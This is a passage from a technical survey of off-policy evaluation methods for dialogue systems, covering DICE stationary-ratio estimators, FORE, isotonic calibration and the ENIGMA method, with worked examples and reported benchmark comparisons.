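The weighted reward per step is $0.25 \times 1.6 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.40$. A session has two steps, so its value is 0.80, as before.

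The flow equation gives these ratios without propensities. Let $f$ be 1 for the question pair and 0 for the others. If every weight were 1, the average of $\zeta(s,a)f(s,a)$ would be 0.25. But half of the logged steps lead to a new opening message, and the target policy replies to 80% of those with a question, so the average of $\zeta(s,a)f(s',a')$ would be 0.40. The two averages should be equal, so questions need more weight. Repeating the check for each pair shows that a question must weigh four times as much as an immediate answer, and that each second step must weigh the same as the step before it. The analyst can estimate the 80% by counting sampled replies, so the method doesn't need the target policy's probabilities either.

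Estimating the ratio this way also corrects for chance variation in the log. If 60 of 100 logged sessions contain the question, the frequencies in the log become 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratios become 1.33 and 0.5. These are the same weights that fitted propensities gave, and the estimate is again 0.80. The match is exact because each of the four pairs can have its own weight. A neural network that assigns weights to free text would correct only part of the variation.

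### DualDICE, step by step

Solving for each weight separately is impossible when the pairs number in the millions. Nachum and colleagues instead turn the problem into an optimization that a neural network can handle, starting from a fact about parabolas. For $m > 0$, the expression $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. With the question's two frequencies, $m = 0.25$ and $n = 0.40$, the minimum is at 1.6, which is the stationary ratio. Doing the same for all pairs at once gives

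$$\min_{x}\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[x(s,a)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)],$$

and the minimizing function is $\zeta$. The log supplies the first average. The second runs over pairs that the target policy would visit, and there is no record of those.

A change of variables removes this obstacle. Let $\nu$ be the function that satisfies

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')\mid s,a], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

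If $x$ were a reward, $\nu(s,a)$ would be the total discounted reward that the target policy collects from this pair onward. Each $x$ therefore has exactly one $\nu$. In the unavailable average, neighboring terms now cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nu(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\nu(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

Only the first step remains, and the analyst can estimate it from recorded first states and sampled first replies. The objective becomes

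$$\min_\nu\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Bigl[\bigl(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')\mid s,a]\bigr)^2\Bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The expression inside the square, called the Bellman residual (here with zero reward), is $x$ written in terms of $\nu$. Minimizing over $\nu$ is therefore the same as minimizing over $x$, and the residual of the best $\nu$ equals the stationary ratio.

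The squared residual is hard to estimate without bias because the residual contains an average over all possible next states, and the log records only one next state after each action. Suppose $\nu$ is 1 now and will be 0 or 2 at the next step with equal probability, and take $\gamma = 1$. The true residual is 0, but the square computed from a single next state is always 1. An unbiased estimate of the square would need two independent next states for the same state-action pair, so the same user would have to respond twice to the same message. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

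DualDICE avoids it with the identity $\tfrac12 y^2 = \max_z\,(yz - \tfrac12 z^2)$, where the maximum is at $z = y$. Using it for the residual of every pair introduces a second function, $\zeta$:

$$\min_\nu \max_\zeta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\bigl[\{\nu(s,a) - \gamma\nu(s',a')\}\,\zeta(s,a) - \tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\bigr] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The objective no longer squares the residual, so one recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the objective and its gradient. For any $\nu$, the $\zeta$ that maximizes the objective is the residual, so at the solution, called a saddle point, $\zeta$ is the stationary ratio. In practice, the analyst trains one network for $\nu$ to lower the objective and another for $\zeta$ to raise it, then discards $\nu$ and averages the logged rewards, weighted by $\zeta$.

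The terms that contain $\nu$ are the two sides of the flow equation, with $\nu$ as the test function $f$. Training pushes $\nu$ toward functions for which the two sides differ, and $\zeta$ toward weights that make them equal. A function used like $\nu$ is called a critic.

Nachum and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the value estimate is bounded by a sum of three terms. The first depends on how well the two networks can represent the solution, the second depends on how close training gets to it, and the third shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of transitions $N$. A larger network reduces the representation error but makes the training error harder to control.

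The researchers compared DualDICE with an earlier type of ratio estimator that uses importance ratios at each step. On Taxi, which has few enough states to solve exactly with matrix algebra, the two were about equally accurate. They used neural networks on Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole, and on Reacher, which has continuous actions. DualDICE's estimates were close to the true values on both, and closer when the behavior policy resembled the target policy. The older method did poorly on Cartpole and learned nothing useful on Reacher, and it did worse still when the researchers gave it an estimated behavior policy instead of the true one. These results support the behavior-agnostic approach, but they compare it with only one way of using fitted propensities.

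Other convex functions can replace $\tfrac12x^2$ in the objective. On a task of crossing a square room, $\tfrac23|x|^{3/2}$ gave consistently lower errors, and Nachum and colleagues also used it for Cartpole and Reacher.

### Without discounting, the scale is missing

A rating at the end of a conversation should count in full however long the conversation lasted, so we set $\gamma = 1$. DualDICE fails at this setting because the last term of its objective vanishes and any constant $\nu$ makes the residual, and thus the estimated ratio, zero everywhere.

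This happens because the flow equation fixes the scale of its solution only when $\gamma < 1$. Let $M$ be the sum of all the frequencies. Summing both sides of the equation gives $M = (1-\gamma) + \gamma M$. If $\gamma < 1$, then $M$ must be 1. If $\gamma = 1$, the equation is just $M = M$, and any multiple of a solution is also a solution. In the clarifying-question example, the flow equation required only that one weight be four times the other. Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 satisfy it, but so do 16 and 4, or 0 and 0. The analyst has to add the normalization constraint $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\zeta] = 1$, which leaves only 1.6 and 0.4. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the scale is only weakly determined, because the only term that fixes it has a coefficient of $1-\gamma$.

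GenDICE (Ruiyi Zhang and co-authors, 2020) includes this constraint. It looks for weights that make the reweighted log as close as possible to the target policy's stationary distribution. Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *AVG-DICE* that it is more stable than DualDICE at high discount factors. But its objective is no longer convex in one function and concave in the other, a property that convergence proofs rely on. A successor, GradientDICE, restores this property by measuring closeness with a weighted squared distance.

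These methods can enforce normalization with a penalty on $(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\zeta] - 1)^2$. This again puts an average inside a square, and the identity from DualDICE again removes it:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\zeta]-1\bigr)^2 = \max_{\eta}\;\Bigl\{\eta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\zeta]-1\bigr) - \tfrac12\eta^2\Bigr\}.$$

The new variable $\eta$ is a single number, so it adds little to the training.

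### The regularized Lagrangian

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (2020), Mengjiao Yang and co-authors brought DualDICE, GenDICE and related methods under one objective. It starts from a constrained problem: choose nonnegative weights $\zeta$ that maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\zeta r]$, subject to the flow equation and the normalization constraint. Only the true stationary ratio satisfies both constraints, so the maximum is simply the target policy's value. The standard way to handle constraints is to move each one into the objective with a multiplier, a variable that sets the price of violating it. This gives

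$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\zeta\ge 0}\;\min_{Q,\lambda}\;\; & (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)] + \lambda + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\bigl[\zeta(s,a)\{r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) - \lambda\}\bigr] \\ & + \alpha_Q\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[g(Q(s,a))] - \alpha_\zeta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[g(\zeta(s,a))],\end{aligned}$$

where $g$ is a convex function such as half the square. The variables have the following roles:

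- $Q(s,a)$ is the multiplier for the flow equation at that pair. Without penalties and with $\gamma < 1$, it measures the discounted future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, up to a constant.
- $\lambda$ is the multiplier for normalization. With $\gamma = 1$ and no penalties, it equals the target policy's average reward per step, which is 0.40 in the example. With $\gamma < 1$, the exact problem does not need it, because the flow equation already fixes the scale.
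- $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_\zeta$ are not multipliers. The analyst chooses them to set how strongly the objective penalizes large values of $Q$ and $\zeta$.

Penalizing $\zeta$ makes the optimization better behaved and leaves the exact solution for $\zeta$ unchanged, since no other weights satisfy the constraints. But it distorts $Q$, so the analyst should compute the value from the weighted rewards. Penalizing $Q$ enforces the flow equation less strictly, so the best $\zeta$ can put extra weight on well-rated pairs, which pushes the estimate upward.

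DualDICE is a special case. Its saddle point results from dropping the reward, $\lambda$ and the requirement that $\zeta$ be nonnegative, then setting $\alpha_Q = 0$, $\alpha_\zeta = 1$, $g(x) = x^2/2$ and $Q = -\nu$.

### What the analyst has to supply

The analyst needs logged transitions (a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state) and a sample of first messages. The analyst must also sample the target policy's replies to those first messages and to the logged histories. Sampling takes one call to the target system per logged turn, or several to reduce noise.

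The method doesn't use action probabilities from either the behavior policy or the target policy. A log that pools four unlabeled versions of a system needs no special treatment, because $d^{\mathcal D}$ is the frequency of each pair in the pool. The target policy can be a language model that returns text without likelihoods.

Coverage is still required, and Nachum and colleagues also assume that the ratios have a finite upper bound. Van der Laan and Kallus propose a fallback when coverage fails and rewards are never negative. Their estimator counts only the rewards the target policy earns before it first reaches a pair missing from the log, which gives a lower bound on the policy's value. If the behavior policy never asks a clarifying question, this bound is 0.08, the same as the ordinary importance sampling estimate. The method also measures how much of the target policy's behavior the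 log covers, here 20%, so the analyst can see that the bound is loose.

### Unstable training and no held-out test

The main practical weakness of these methods is that they require solving a saddle-point problem, in which two networks train against each other and progress by one can undo progress by the other. Che and colleagues report that such methods are less stable than ordinary training and generally lack convergence guarantees with neural networks.

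Even stable training can give wrong weights if the critic is too simple. Suppose the critic in the two-step example can depend on the step number but not on what the agent did. A weight of 1 on every pair then satisfies the flow equation for every test function the critic can represent. The resulting estimate is 0.65, the log's mean rating, and the error doesn't show up in the objective. Guarantees for these methods therefore require a critic rich enough to detect any error the candidate weights could produce, a condition that van der Laan and Kallus call quite restrictive.

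Model selection is also difficult. An analyst can check how well a fitted behavior policy predicts held-out replies, but can't check an estimated stationary ratio this way because logs don't record the correct weights. A small value of the saddle-point objective may mean that the weights are good or that the critic is poor. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) note in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem has no standard held-out loss for choosing a model or deciding when to stop training.

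Researchers have responded to these weaknesses in several ways. All the tests described below use simulated environments, where researchers can run the target policy to learn its true value. None of the tests involves text or human ratings.

### Averaging importance weights

Che and colleagues replace the saddle point with a regression. For a log of $n$ transitions from $K$ sessions, they estimate the ratio for a state $s$ as

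$$\hat\zeta(s) = \frac{n}{K}\,(1-\gamma)\;\times\;\text{the average of } \gamma^{t}\rho_{0:t-1} \text{ over all visits to } s,$$

where $t$ is the step at which the visit occurs and $\rho_{0:t-1}$ is the product of the importance ratios before it. When states are too numerous to count visits, a model learns to predict $\gamma^t\rho_{0:t-1}$ from the state. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, apart from a normalization penalty.

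The regression is simpler to train, but it again requires the behavior policy's probabilities and products of ratios. Averaging reduces the noise in these products only where different sessions pass through the same state. The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the later products, but not when the reward is a single undiscounted rating at the end of a session.

The tests covered classic control tasks such as Cartpole and Acrobot and simulated robots such as Hopper and Walker, with a discount factor of 0.95. The new estimator had the lowest error on most tasks and about matched the best alternative on Hopper and Cartpole. But Che and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing its settings after comparing estimates with the true values, which an analyst with only a log cannot do. When they changed the discount factor on Walker without retuning, it had higher error than two competitors. Most of the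 older ratio estimators did worse than off-policy temporal-difference learning, a standard method that learns a value function instead of a ratio.

### Solving the flow equation by repeated fitting

Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE) removes the critic and stays behavior-agnostic. The method starts with a weight of 1 for every pair. It then puts the current weights into the right-hand side of the flow equation, computes new weights from the left-hand side, and repeats. In the two-step example with $\gamma = 0.9$, exact updates give:

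| | Question | Immediate answer | Answer after clarification | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 1 update | 1.76 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After 2 updates | 1.62 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 1.68 | 0.42 | 1.52 | 0.38 |

The first update corrects the weights for the first step, and the second update extends the correction to the second step. The limit differs slightly from 1.6 and 0.4 because discounting gives second steps less weight.

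With too many pairs for exact updates, FORE fits a model $h$ of the logarithm of the ratio. Write $x_i$ for a logged pair, $x_i^+$ for the next state together with a reply sampled from the target policy, and $\zeta_k$ for the current weights. Each update then minimizes

$$\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h(x_i)}\Bigr) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[h(s_0,a_0)] - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_i \zeta_k(x_i)\,h(x_i^+)}{\sum_i \zeta_k(x_i)}.$$

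This is a single minimization, so it avoids the instability that a competing maximization can cause. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that each exact update multiplies the distance from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The fitting step uses the same measure, so it preserves this progress. Besides coverage and some technical conditions, the method only requires the model class to contain a good approximation of the true ratio.

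The guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Part of the bound on the statistical error grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 1$, the updates may not bring the weights closer to their true values. Van der Laan and Kallus treat that case separately.

### Rescaling a finished estimate

An estimated ratio may rank the pairs correctly but have the wrong values. In the two-step example, an estimator might return 3 and 1 instead of 1.6 and 0.4. Isotonic Bellman calibration, also by van der Laan and Kallus, fits a nondecreasing function that corrects the estimated weights. Here, the function should map 3 to 1.6 and 1 to 0.4. The method applies FORE's updates to this one-dimensional function without changing the original model. The weights are calibrated when applying the flow equation once more leaves the average weight unchanged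 within each group of pairs that share a weight.

They tested the method on four estimators: FORE, DualDICE, minimax weight learning (another saddle-point method) and NeuralDICE, a version of the regularized Lagrangian that penalizes $\zeta$ but not $Q$. One set of tasks came from D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, and the other involved balancing a pole on a cart indefinitely. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated value.

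| Estimator | Robots, before | Robots, after | Cart and pole, before | Cart and pole, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |

FORE was the most accurate method before calibration and the only one that calibration made worse. Its lead may partly reflect a difference in training, since it trained until its loss on held-out data stopped improving, while the other methods ran for a fixed number of updates.

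Mean error on the robot tasks fell from 2.99 to 0.71, but one task, a running robot with expert data, accounts for more than half of the initial error. Without that task, mean error fell from about 1.43 to 0.76. The calibrated estimates were also medians of ten models, while the uncalibrated ones came from a single model, so part of the gain may come from combining models.

The effect also depended on how evenly the original weights were spread. When the effective sample size was at least half of the log, calibration reduced the error by 81%. When it was below a tenth of the log, calibration increased the error by 17%. Long conversations with free text probably have effective sample sizes in this lower range.

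These results count against using calibration error to choose between estimators, even though an analyst can estimate it on held-out data without knowing the true value. On the robot tasks, FORE had by far the largest calibration error before correction (63.9) and the smallest value error, while NeuralDICE had the smallest calibration error (0.063) and the largest value error.

### No consistent winner within the family

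*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, September 2026) compares a new method with three baselines from the DICE family. The new method learns a value function from a mixture of one-step and two-step predictions. It needs importance ratios with an estimated behavior policy in the denominator, but multiplies at most two of them. The methods were tested on two small simulations, one of which hides part of the state, and four robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. BestDICE is the setting of the regularized Lagrangian that Yang and co-authors recommend. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated value over 100 repetitions.

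| Task | Mixed residual | DualDICE | GenDICE | BestDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, full state | 0.047 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 |
| Simulation, partly hidden state | 0.001 | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Opening a door | 0.115 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 |
| Opening a drawer | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 |
| Pressing a button | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Opening a faucet | 0.159 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 |

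GenDICE was the most accurate of the three DICE methods on five of the six tasks, but on the sixth its error was about 450 times that of BestDICE. An analyst with only a log could not have reliably told whether their task was like the five or like the sixth.

The mixed-residual method had the lowest error on five of the six tasks, which suggests that avoiding the behavior policy does not by itself make estimates more accurate. Its lead over GenDICE on the door and the drawer may be due to chance, and the comparison comes from the method's own developers. In the fully observed simulation, they deliberately limited their behavior model to three of the state's five variables. BestDICE had lower error than the mixed-residual method only on that task, which is consistent with behavior-agnostic methods helping most when the behavior policy is hard to model, but DualDICE and GenDICE did worse than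 the mixed-residual method there. The behavior policies for the robot arm, which chose four numbers at each step, were also much easier to model than a person's choice of words.

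## Fitting the stationary ratio to conversations: the ENIGMA method

Jiang and colleagues were the first to fit a stationary ratio to conversation logs. They call their method ENIGMA, from letters in "Evaluating Dialog Systems Automatically". ENIGMA uses one setting of the regularized Lagrangian, an objective that two of the five authors, Bo Dai and Mengjiao Yang, had also worked on.

Conversations differ from the robot and pole-balancing tasks of earlier DICE papers in that sessions end after different numbers of turns and almost every history in a log is new. ENIGMA handles the varying lengths with padding and the new histories with a pretrained language model.

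### Padding sessions to one length

Without discounting, DICE methods estimate the average reward per step in a process that never ends. The simplest way to turn conversations into such a process is to start a new session as soon as the last one ends, but the average reward per step then depends on session length as well as ratings.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a target policy that produces one conversation with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. Users rate the less likely one 0 and the more likely one 1, so the policy's value is 0.8. If the conversations have $t_1$ and $t_2$ turns respectively, joining them end to end gives an average reward per step of

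$$\frac{0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1}{0.2\,t_1 + 0.8\,t_2}.$$

The table shows this average for two choices of length, along with the average when every session takes up exactly 12 steps.

| Turns in the session rated 0 | Turns in the session rated 1 | Reward per step, no padding | Reward per step, padded to 12 | Padded figure times 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.089 | 0.067 | 0.8 |

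Without padding, the same policy looks 50% better when its good conversations are the short ones. To convert the result back into a rating, the analyst would need the target policy's mean session length (6 turns in the top row and 9 in the bottom row), which they have not observed.

ENIGMA instead sets a length $T_{\max}$ greater than the number of turns in any conversation. When a conversation ends after $T$ turns, the process moves through padding states numbered $T+1$ to $T_{\max}$. In each one, the agent's only action is to move on, and the reward is zero. The last padding state leads to the opening message of a new conversation.

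Jiang and colleagues prove that this padded process has exactly one stationary distribution. For a real turn with history $h_t$ and reply $a_t$, it is

$$d^\pi(h_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{T_{\max}}\;p(u_0)\left[\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,p(u_k\mid h_k,a_k)\right]\pi(a_t\mid h_t),$$

which is the probability that a session with the target policy passes through this turn, divided by the padded length. The average reward per step is therefore

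$$\rho_A(\pi) = \frac{V(\pi)}{T_{\max}}.$$

The proof groups state-action pairs by their position in the session. Every pair at position 4 comes from a pair at position 3 and leads to one at position 5, so all positions must have the same total frequency. There are $T_{\max}$ positions, so each total is $1/T_{\max}$. This needs a direct argument because the process is periodic, returning to an opening message every $T_{\max}$ steps, and the usual theorem on convergence to a stationary distribution doesn't cover periodic processes.

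The padding states also have stationary ratios. The ratio for padding state $t$ is the share of the target policy's sessions that end before turn $t$, divided by the same share in the log. The ratio for the final padding state must be 1, since every session passes through it.

### The objective

With $\gamma = 1$, ENIGMA solves

$$\max_{\zeta\ge0}\;\min_{\nu,\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Bigl[\zeta(h,a)\{\nu(h',a')-\nu(h,a)\} + \lambda\{\zeta(h,a)-1\} - \alpha_\zeta\,\zeta(h,a)^2\Bigr],$$

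where $h'$ is the next history in the log and $a'$ is the target policy's reply to it. The critic $\nu$, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the penalty work as in the regularized Lagrangian. Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha_\zeta = 1$.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020) recommend a nearly identical configuration, which they call BestDICE. They found that dropping either the normalization constraint or the requirement that weights be nonnegative made training less stable and the estimates less accurate.

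The objective above leaves out the reward, so the weights don't depend on the ratings, and a single fit can serve several rating scales. This is useful for the flight-booking data, where Jiang and colleagues collected three scores per session. However, the mini-batch version of their algorithm adds a term $\alpha_R\,\zeta\,r$ at the last turn, which ties the weights to one rating scale unless $\alpha_R = 0$. Yang and colleagues found that such a term hardly changed the estimates when they also penalized $\zeta$, although they preferred to include it.

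### One encoder with two outputs

Because histories almost never repeat, the weights have to come from a model that generalizes across similar conversations. Jiang and colleagues start from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text. They keep its encoder, which turns text into vectors, and replace its word-prediction layer with two small two-layer networks, or heads. Given a history and a reply, one head outputs $\zeta$ and the other outputs $\nu$, each a single number.

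The padding states contain no text, so each has its own trainable value of $\zeta$ and of $\nu$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is also a trainable number.

ENIGMA squares the output of the $\zeta$ head to keep the weights nonnegative, so an output of −1.2 becomes a weight of 1.44. But the slope of the square is zero at zero, so a pair's weight recovers slowly once it has fallen close to zero.

To support the use of pretraining, Jiang and colleagues plot the encoder's vectors in two dimensions. With the pretrained encoder, logged pairs and pairs from the target policy largely overlap, whereas with a randomly initialized encoder the vectors are scattered. The overlap makes it easier to learn moderate weights. But two replies that lie close together in such a plot may still lead to different ratings, for instance if they name different flights.

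### Scoring logged and target replies in one pass

For each turn, the objective includes $\zeta$ and $\nu$ for the logged reply and $\nu$ for the target policy's reply to the same history. Encoding each text separately would take 20 passes for a ten-turn session, and most of them would reprocess the same opening messages.

ENIGMA scores the whole session in a single pass. The input contains the user's opening message, the logged reply, the target's reply, the user's next message, the next logged reply, and so on. An attention mask, which sets what other text the encoder can use when it processes a given word, follows these rules:

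- Words in the same message can draw on each other.
- A user message can draw on all earlier user messages and logged replies.
- A logged reply and the target's alternative to it can both draw on the preceding logged history, but not on each other.
- No later message can draw on a target reply.

The last rule matters because the user never saw the target's reply. If the user's next message is "yes, the cheaper one", it answers the logged reply. Treating it as an answer to the target's reply would give the model a conversation that never took place.

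Transformers also need each word's position in the text as input. Position numbers for the target's reply start at the same value as those for the logged reply, and numbering for the user's next message continues from the end of the logged reply. Each reply is therefore numbered as if it directly followed the history.

### The training loop

To evaluate one target system, the mini-batch version of the algorithm works as follows:

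1. Give the target system every logged history and store one reply to each.
2. Draw a small batch of sessions and pad them to $T_{\max}$.
3. Compute $\zeta$ and $\nu$ for all turns, using the encoder for real turns and the stored numbers for padding.
4. Evaluate the objective, with the final padding step placed before the opening message to close the loop.
5. Change $\nu$ and $\lambda$ to lower the objective and $\zeta$ to raise it. Return to step 2 until training converges.
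6. Compute $\zeta$ once more for the last real turn of every session, and average the ratings with these weights.

The fourth step links the end of each session to that session's own opening message, whereas the theorem links it to a newly drawn one. Both give the same objective when averaged over the log, because the final padding state has the same $\zeta$ and $\nu$ in every session.

In the fifth step, one backward pass computes all the gradients, and the algorithm reverses the sign of those for $\zeta$. Both heads share the encoder, so its parameters receive updates from opposing objectives. The base learning rate is 0.0002, and the rates for the $\nu$ head and $\lambda$ are 2 and 100 times as high. Jiang and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with eight V100 graphics processors. Every new target system needs its own replies and fit.

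### The final average

The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i R_i}{\sum_i \zeta_i},$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the weight at the last real turn of session $i$ and $R_i$ is the session's rating. Jiang and colleagues call the division post-normalization. It is the self-normalization from ordinary importance sampling, and the resemblance is close. Since the state is the full history, the exact stationary ratio at the last turn equals the session's importance weight $w(\tau)$.

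The paper's main text averages over all state-action pairs instead of last turns only. This average estimates $V(\pi)/T_{\max}$, so the analyst has to multiply it by $T_{\max}$. With exact ratios, both versions give the same value.

The choice does affect how much the method depends on padding. Joining sessions without padding would multiply all the exact weights at the last turns by the same factor, the log's mean session length divided by the target's. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels this factor, so the last-turn average would be 0.8 in both rows of the earlier table. Padding is necessary for the theorem and for the average over all pairs, but the algorithm's final step would give the right value without it.

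The more important reason to divide is that only $\lambda$ sets the scale of the weights during training. At the exact solution of the objective, $\lambda$ is twice the mean squared weight. In the two-step version of the clarifying-question example, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, so their mean square is 1.36 and $\lambda$ must reach 2.72. Suppose training stops when $\lambda$ is 2, with $\zeta$ and $\nu$ at their best values for that $\lambda$. Each weight is then $2/2.72 \approx 0.74$ times its correct value. The average is 0.59 without division and the correct 0.80 with it.

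The more uneven the weights, the larger $\lambda$ must become. If the effective sample size is a tenth of the log, the mean squared weight is 10 and $\lambda$ must reach 20. This may be why such a high learning rate for $\lambda$ helped.

### Removing one part at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested three of ENIGMA's components on flight-booking agents. They had trained these agents on a human–human corpus, but for the tests they used sessions between people and other automated agents. The table shows how the estimates behaved during training.

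| Version | Behavior of the estimates |
|---|---|
| Full method | Approach the true values |
| Least-squares value function instead of a ratio | Stay at zero, while the training objective oscillates |
| No final division | Fail to approach the true values |
| No pretraining of the encoder | Approach the true values, but with less stability and accuracy |

The failure without division is expected from the argument about $\lambda$. Pretraining made less difference than one might expect, given that the researchers introduced the pretrained model to make up for poor coverage. But flight-booking agents mostly produce template-like replies, and an encoder can learn a few templates from the log alone. Pretraining would probably matter more in open-ended conversation.

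These ablations cover only two of the 24 agents, and the evidence consists of training curves, without average errors over repeated runs. The full method's estimates correlated closely with human scores across all 24 agents, but that doesn't show how much each component contributed.

### Why estimate weights instead of predicting ratings?

A value function, which predicts the final rating from a history and a reply, also needs no behavior policy. Jiang and colleagues prefer DICE because, they argue, a value function is hard to fit when the only reward comes at the end, while the ratio doesn't involve the reward. They also point out that DICE allows constraints, penalties and a final division that stabilize the estimate.

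In a ten-turn session with a single reward, a value function has to match the rating at the last turn. At each of the other nine turns, it only has to match its own prediction for the next turn. A function that is zero everywhere does this at all nine turns and fails only at the last, which would be consistent with the least-squares estimates staying at zero.

But the ratio has a similar problem, since weights of zero also satisfy the undiscounted flow equation at every turn. Both methods also have to propagate information through the whole session, with a value function propagating the rating backward from the last turn and the ratio propagating differences between the policies forward from the first.

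Unlike the least-squares method in the ablation, the full method uses a ratio and divides by the sum of the weights. Using the ratio without the division also failed, so the experiment doesn't show that avoiding the reward made the difference.

Theory also suggests that the gap does not come from a fundamental difference between the methods. In *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), Duan and Wang prove that a fitted value function and DualDICE give the same estimate if $\gamma < 1$ and both of DualDICE's functions come from the same linear family as the value function. Yang and colleagues likewise show that, with linear functions and without the extra constraints, several members of the DICE family reduce to LSTDQ, the least-squares method that stayed at zero in the ablation.

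The log of 100 sessions with 60 clarifying questions gives a simple example of such agreement. A value function fitted to it predicts 0.9 after a question and 0.4 after an immediate answer. The target policy's value is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$, the same as the estimate from stationary ratios. Neural networks and ENIGMA's constraints both break the exact equivalence, so the two approaches may still differ a great deal in how easily they train.

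Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this practical reason for preferring ratios. On a grid task, pole balancing and a robot arm, weighting rewards by the ratios consistently gave better estimates than using value functions. On the grid, they also multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100, or added 5 or 10 to them. The value-based estimates then failed to converge within the same number of updates, while the ratio-based estimates, converted back to the original scale, stayed roughly the same. Using a target network, a slowly changing copy that often stabilizes value fitting, did not change this. However, these experiments varied the size of the rewards but not their frequency.

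Other comparisons favor value functions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a study of 33 evaluation methods in which fitted Q evaluation, a standard way to fit a value function, did surprisingly well for such a simple method. The survey also reports that this method performed best overall in a later benchmark study, although no method there came close to ideal accuracy. Neither study used conversations.

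*Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* did use them, and fitted a value function with a reward only at the end of each dialogue. The training data were 8,438 conversations from MultiWOZ, a corpus in which one person plays a booking system and another plays a customer. The researchers stabilized training with slowly updated copies of the network and took the lowest of several predictions for each reply. They report a strong correlation with human judgments, which is evidence against the idea that a single final reward makes value fitting unworkable. It seems fair to conclude only that one value method failed on two agents in one implementation.

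Leaving the reward out of training also means that the weights have to reflect every difference between the policies, including differences in wording that don't affect the rating. A value function can learn to ignore these differences, which may matter more than stable training when few sessions are rated.

### Later use of the method

A limited search up to October 2026 found no later study that fits a stationary ratio to conversation logs. Google's research site lists the ENIGMA paper under a different title, *Towards Automatic Multi-Turn Turing Test for Dialog System* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which is not a separate study. Jiang and colleagues released their code, so the lack of reuse is not due to a missing implementation.

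The ENIGMA paper suggested extending the method from evaluation to improvement. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which Mengjiao Yang also co-wrote, pursued the broader goal of improving dialogue systems by training task-oriented chatbots on fixed sets of human conversations. It does not address how to estimate an agent's ratings from a log.

BestDICE, the configuration closest to ENIGMA's, is still used as a baseline, though not for conversations, as in the comparison by Biswas and colleagues. Recent work on language-model agents uses other methods. Ozolcer and Bae use fitted propensities, while *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulates the target policy's sessions to avoid estimating density ratios.

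## Evaluating without ratios: simulated users, value functions and semantic matching

All the methods described so far weight logged ratings by a ratio, which can be extreme for free text. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares how likely a behavior policy and a half-randomized target policy were to produce the same episodes. The two probabilities differed by a factor of up to about $10^{15}$ on one of the four benchmarks, and up to about 66 million on the one with the least extreme ratios. With weights this large, a single session can determine the whole estimate, even if the analyst knows every propensity exactly.

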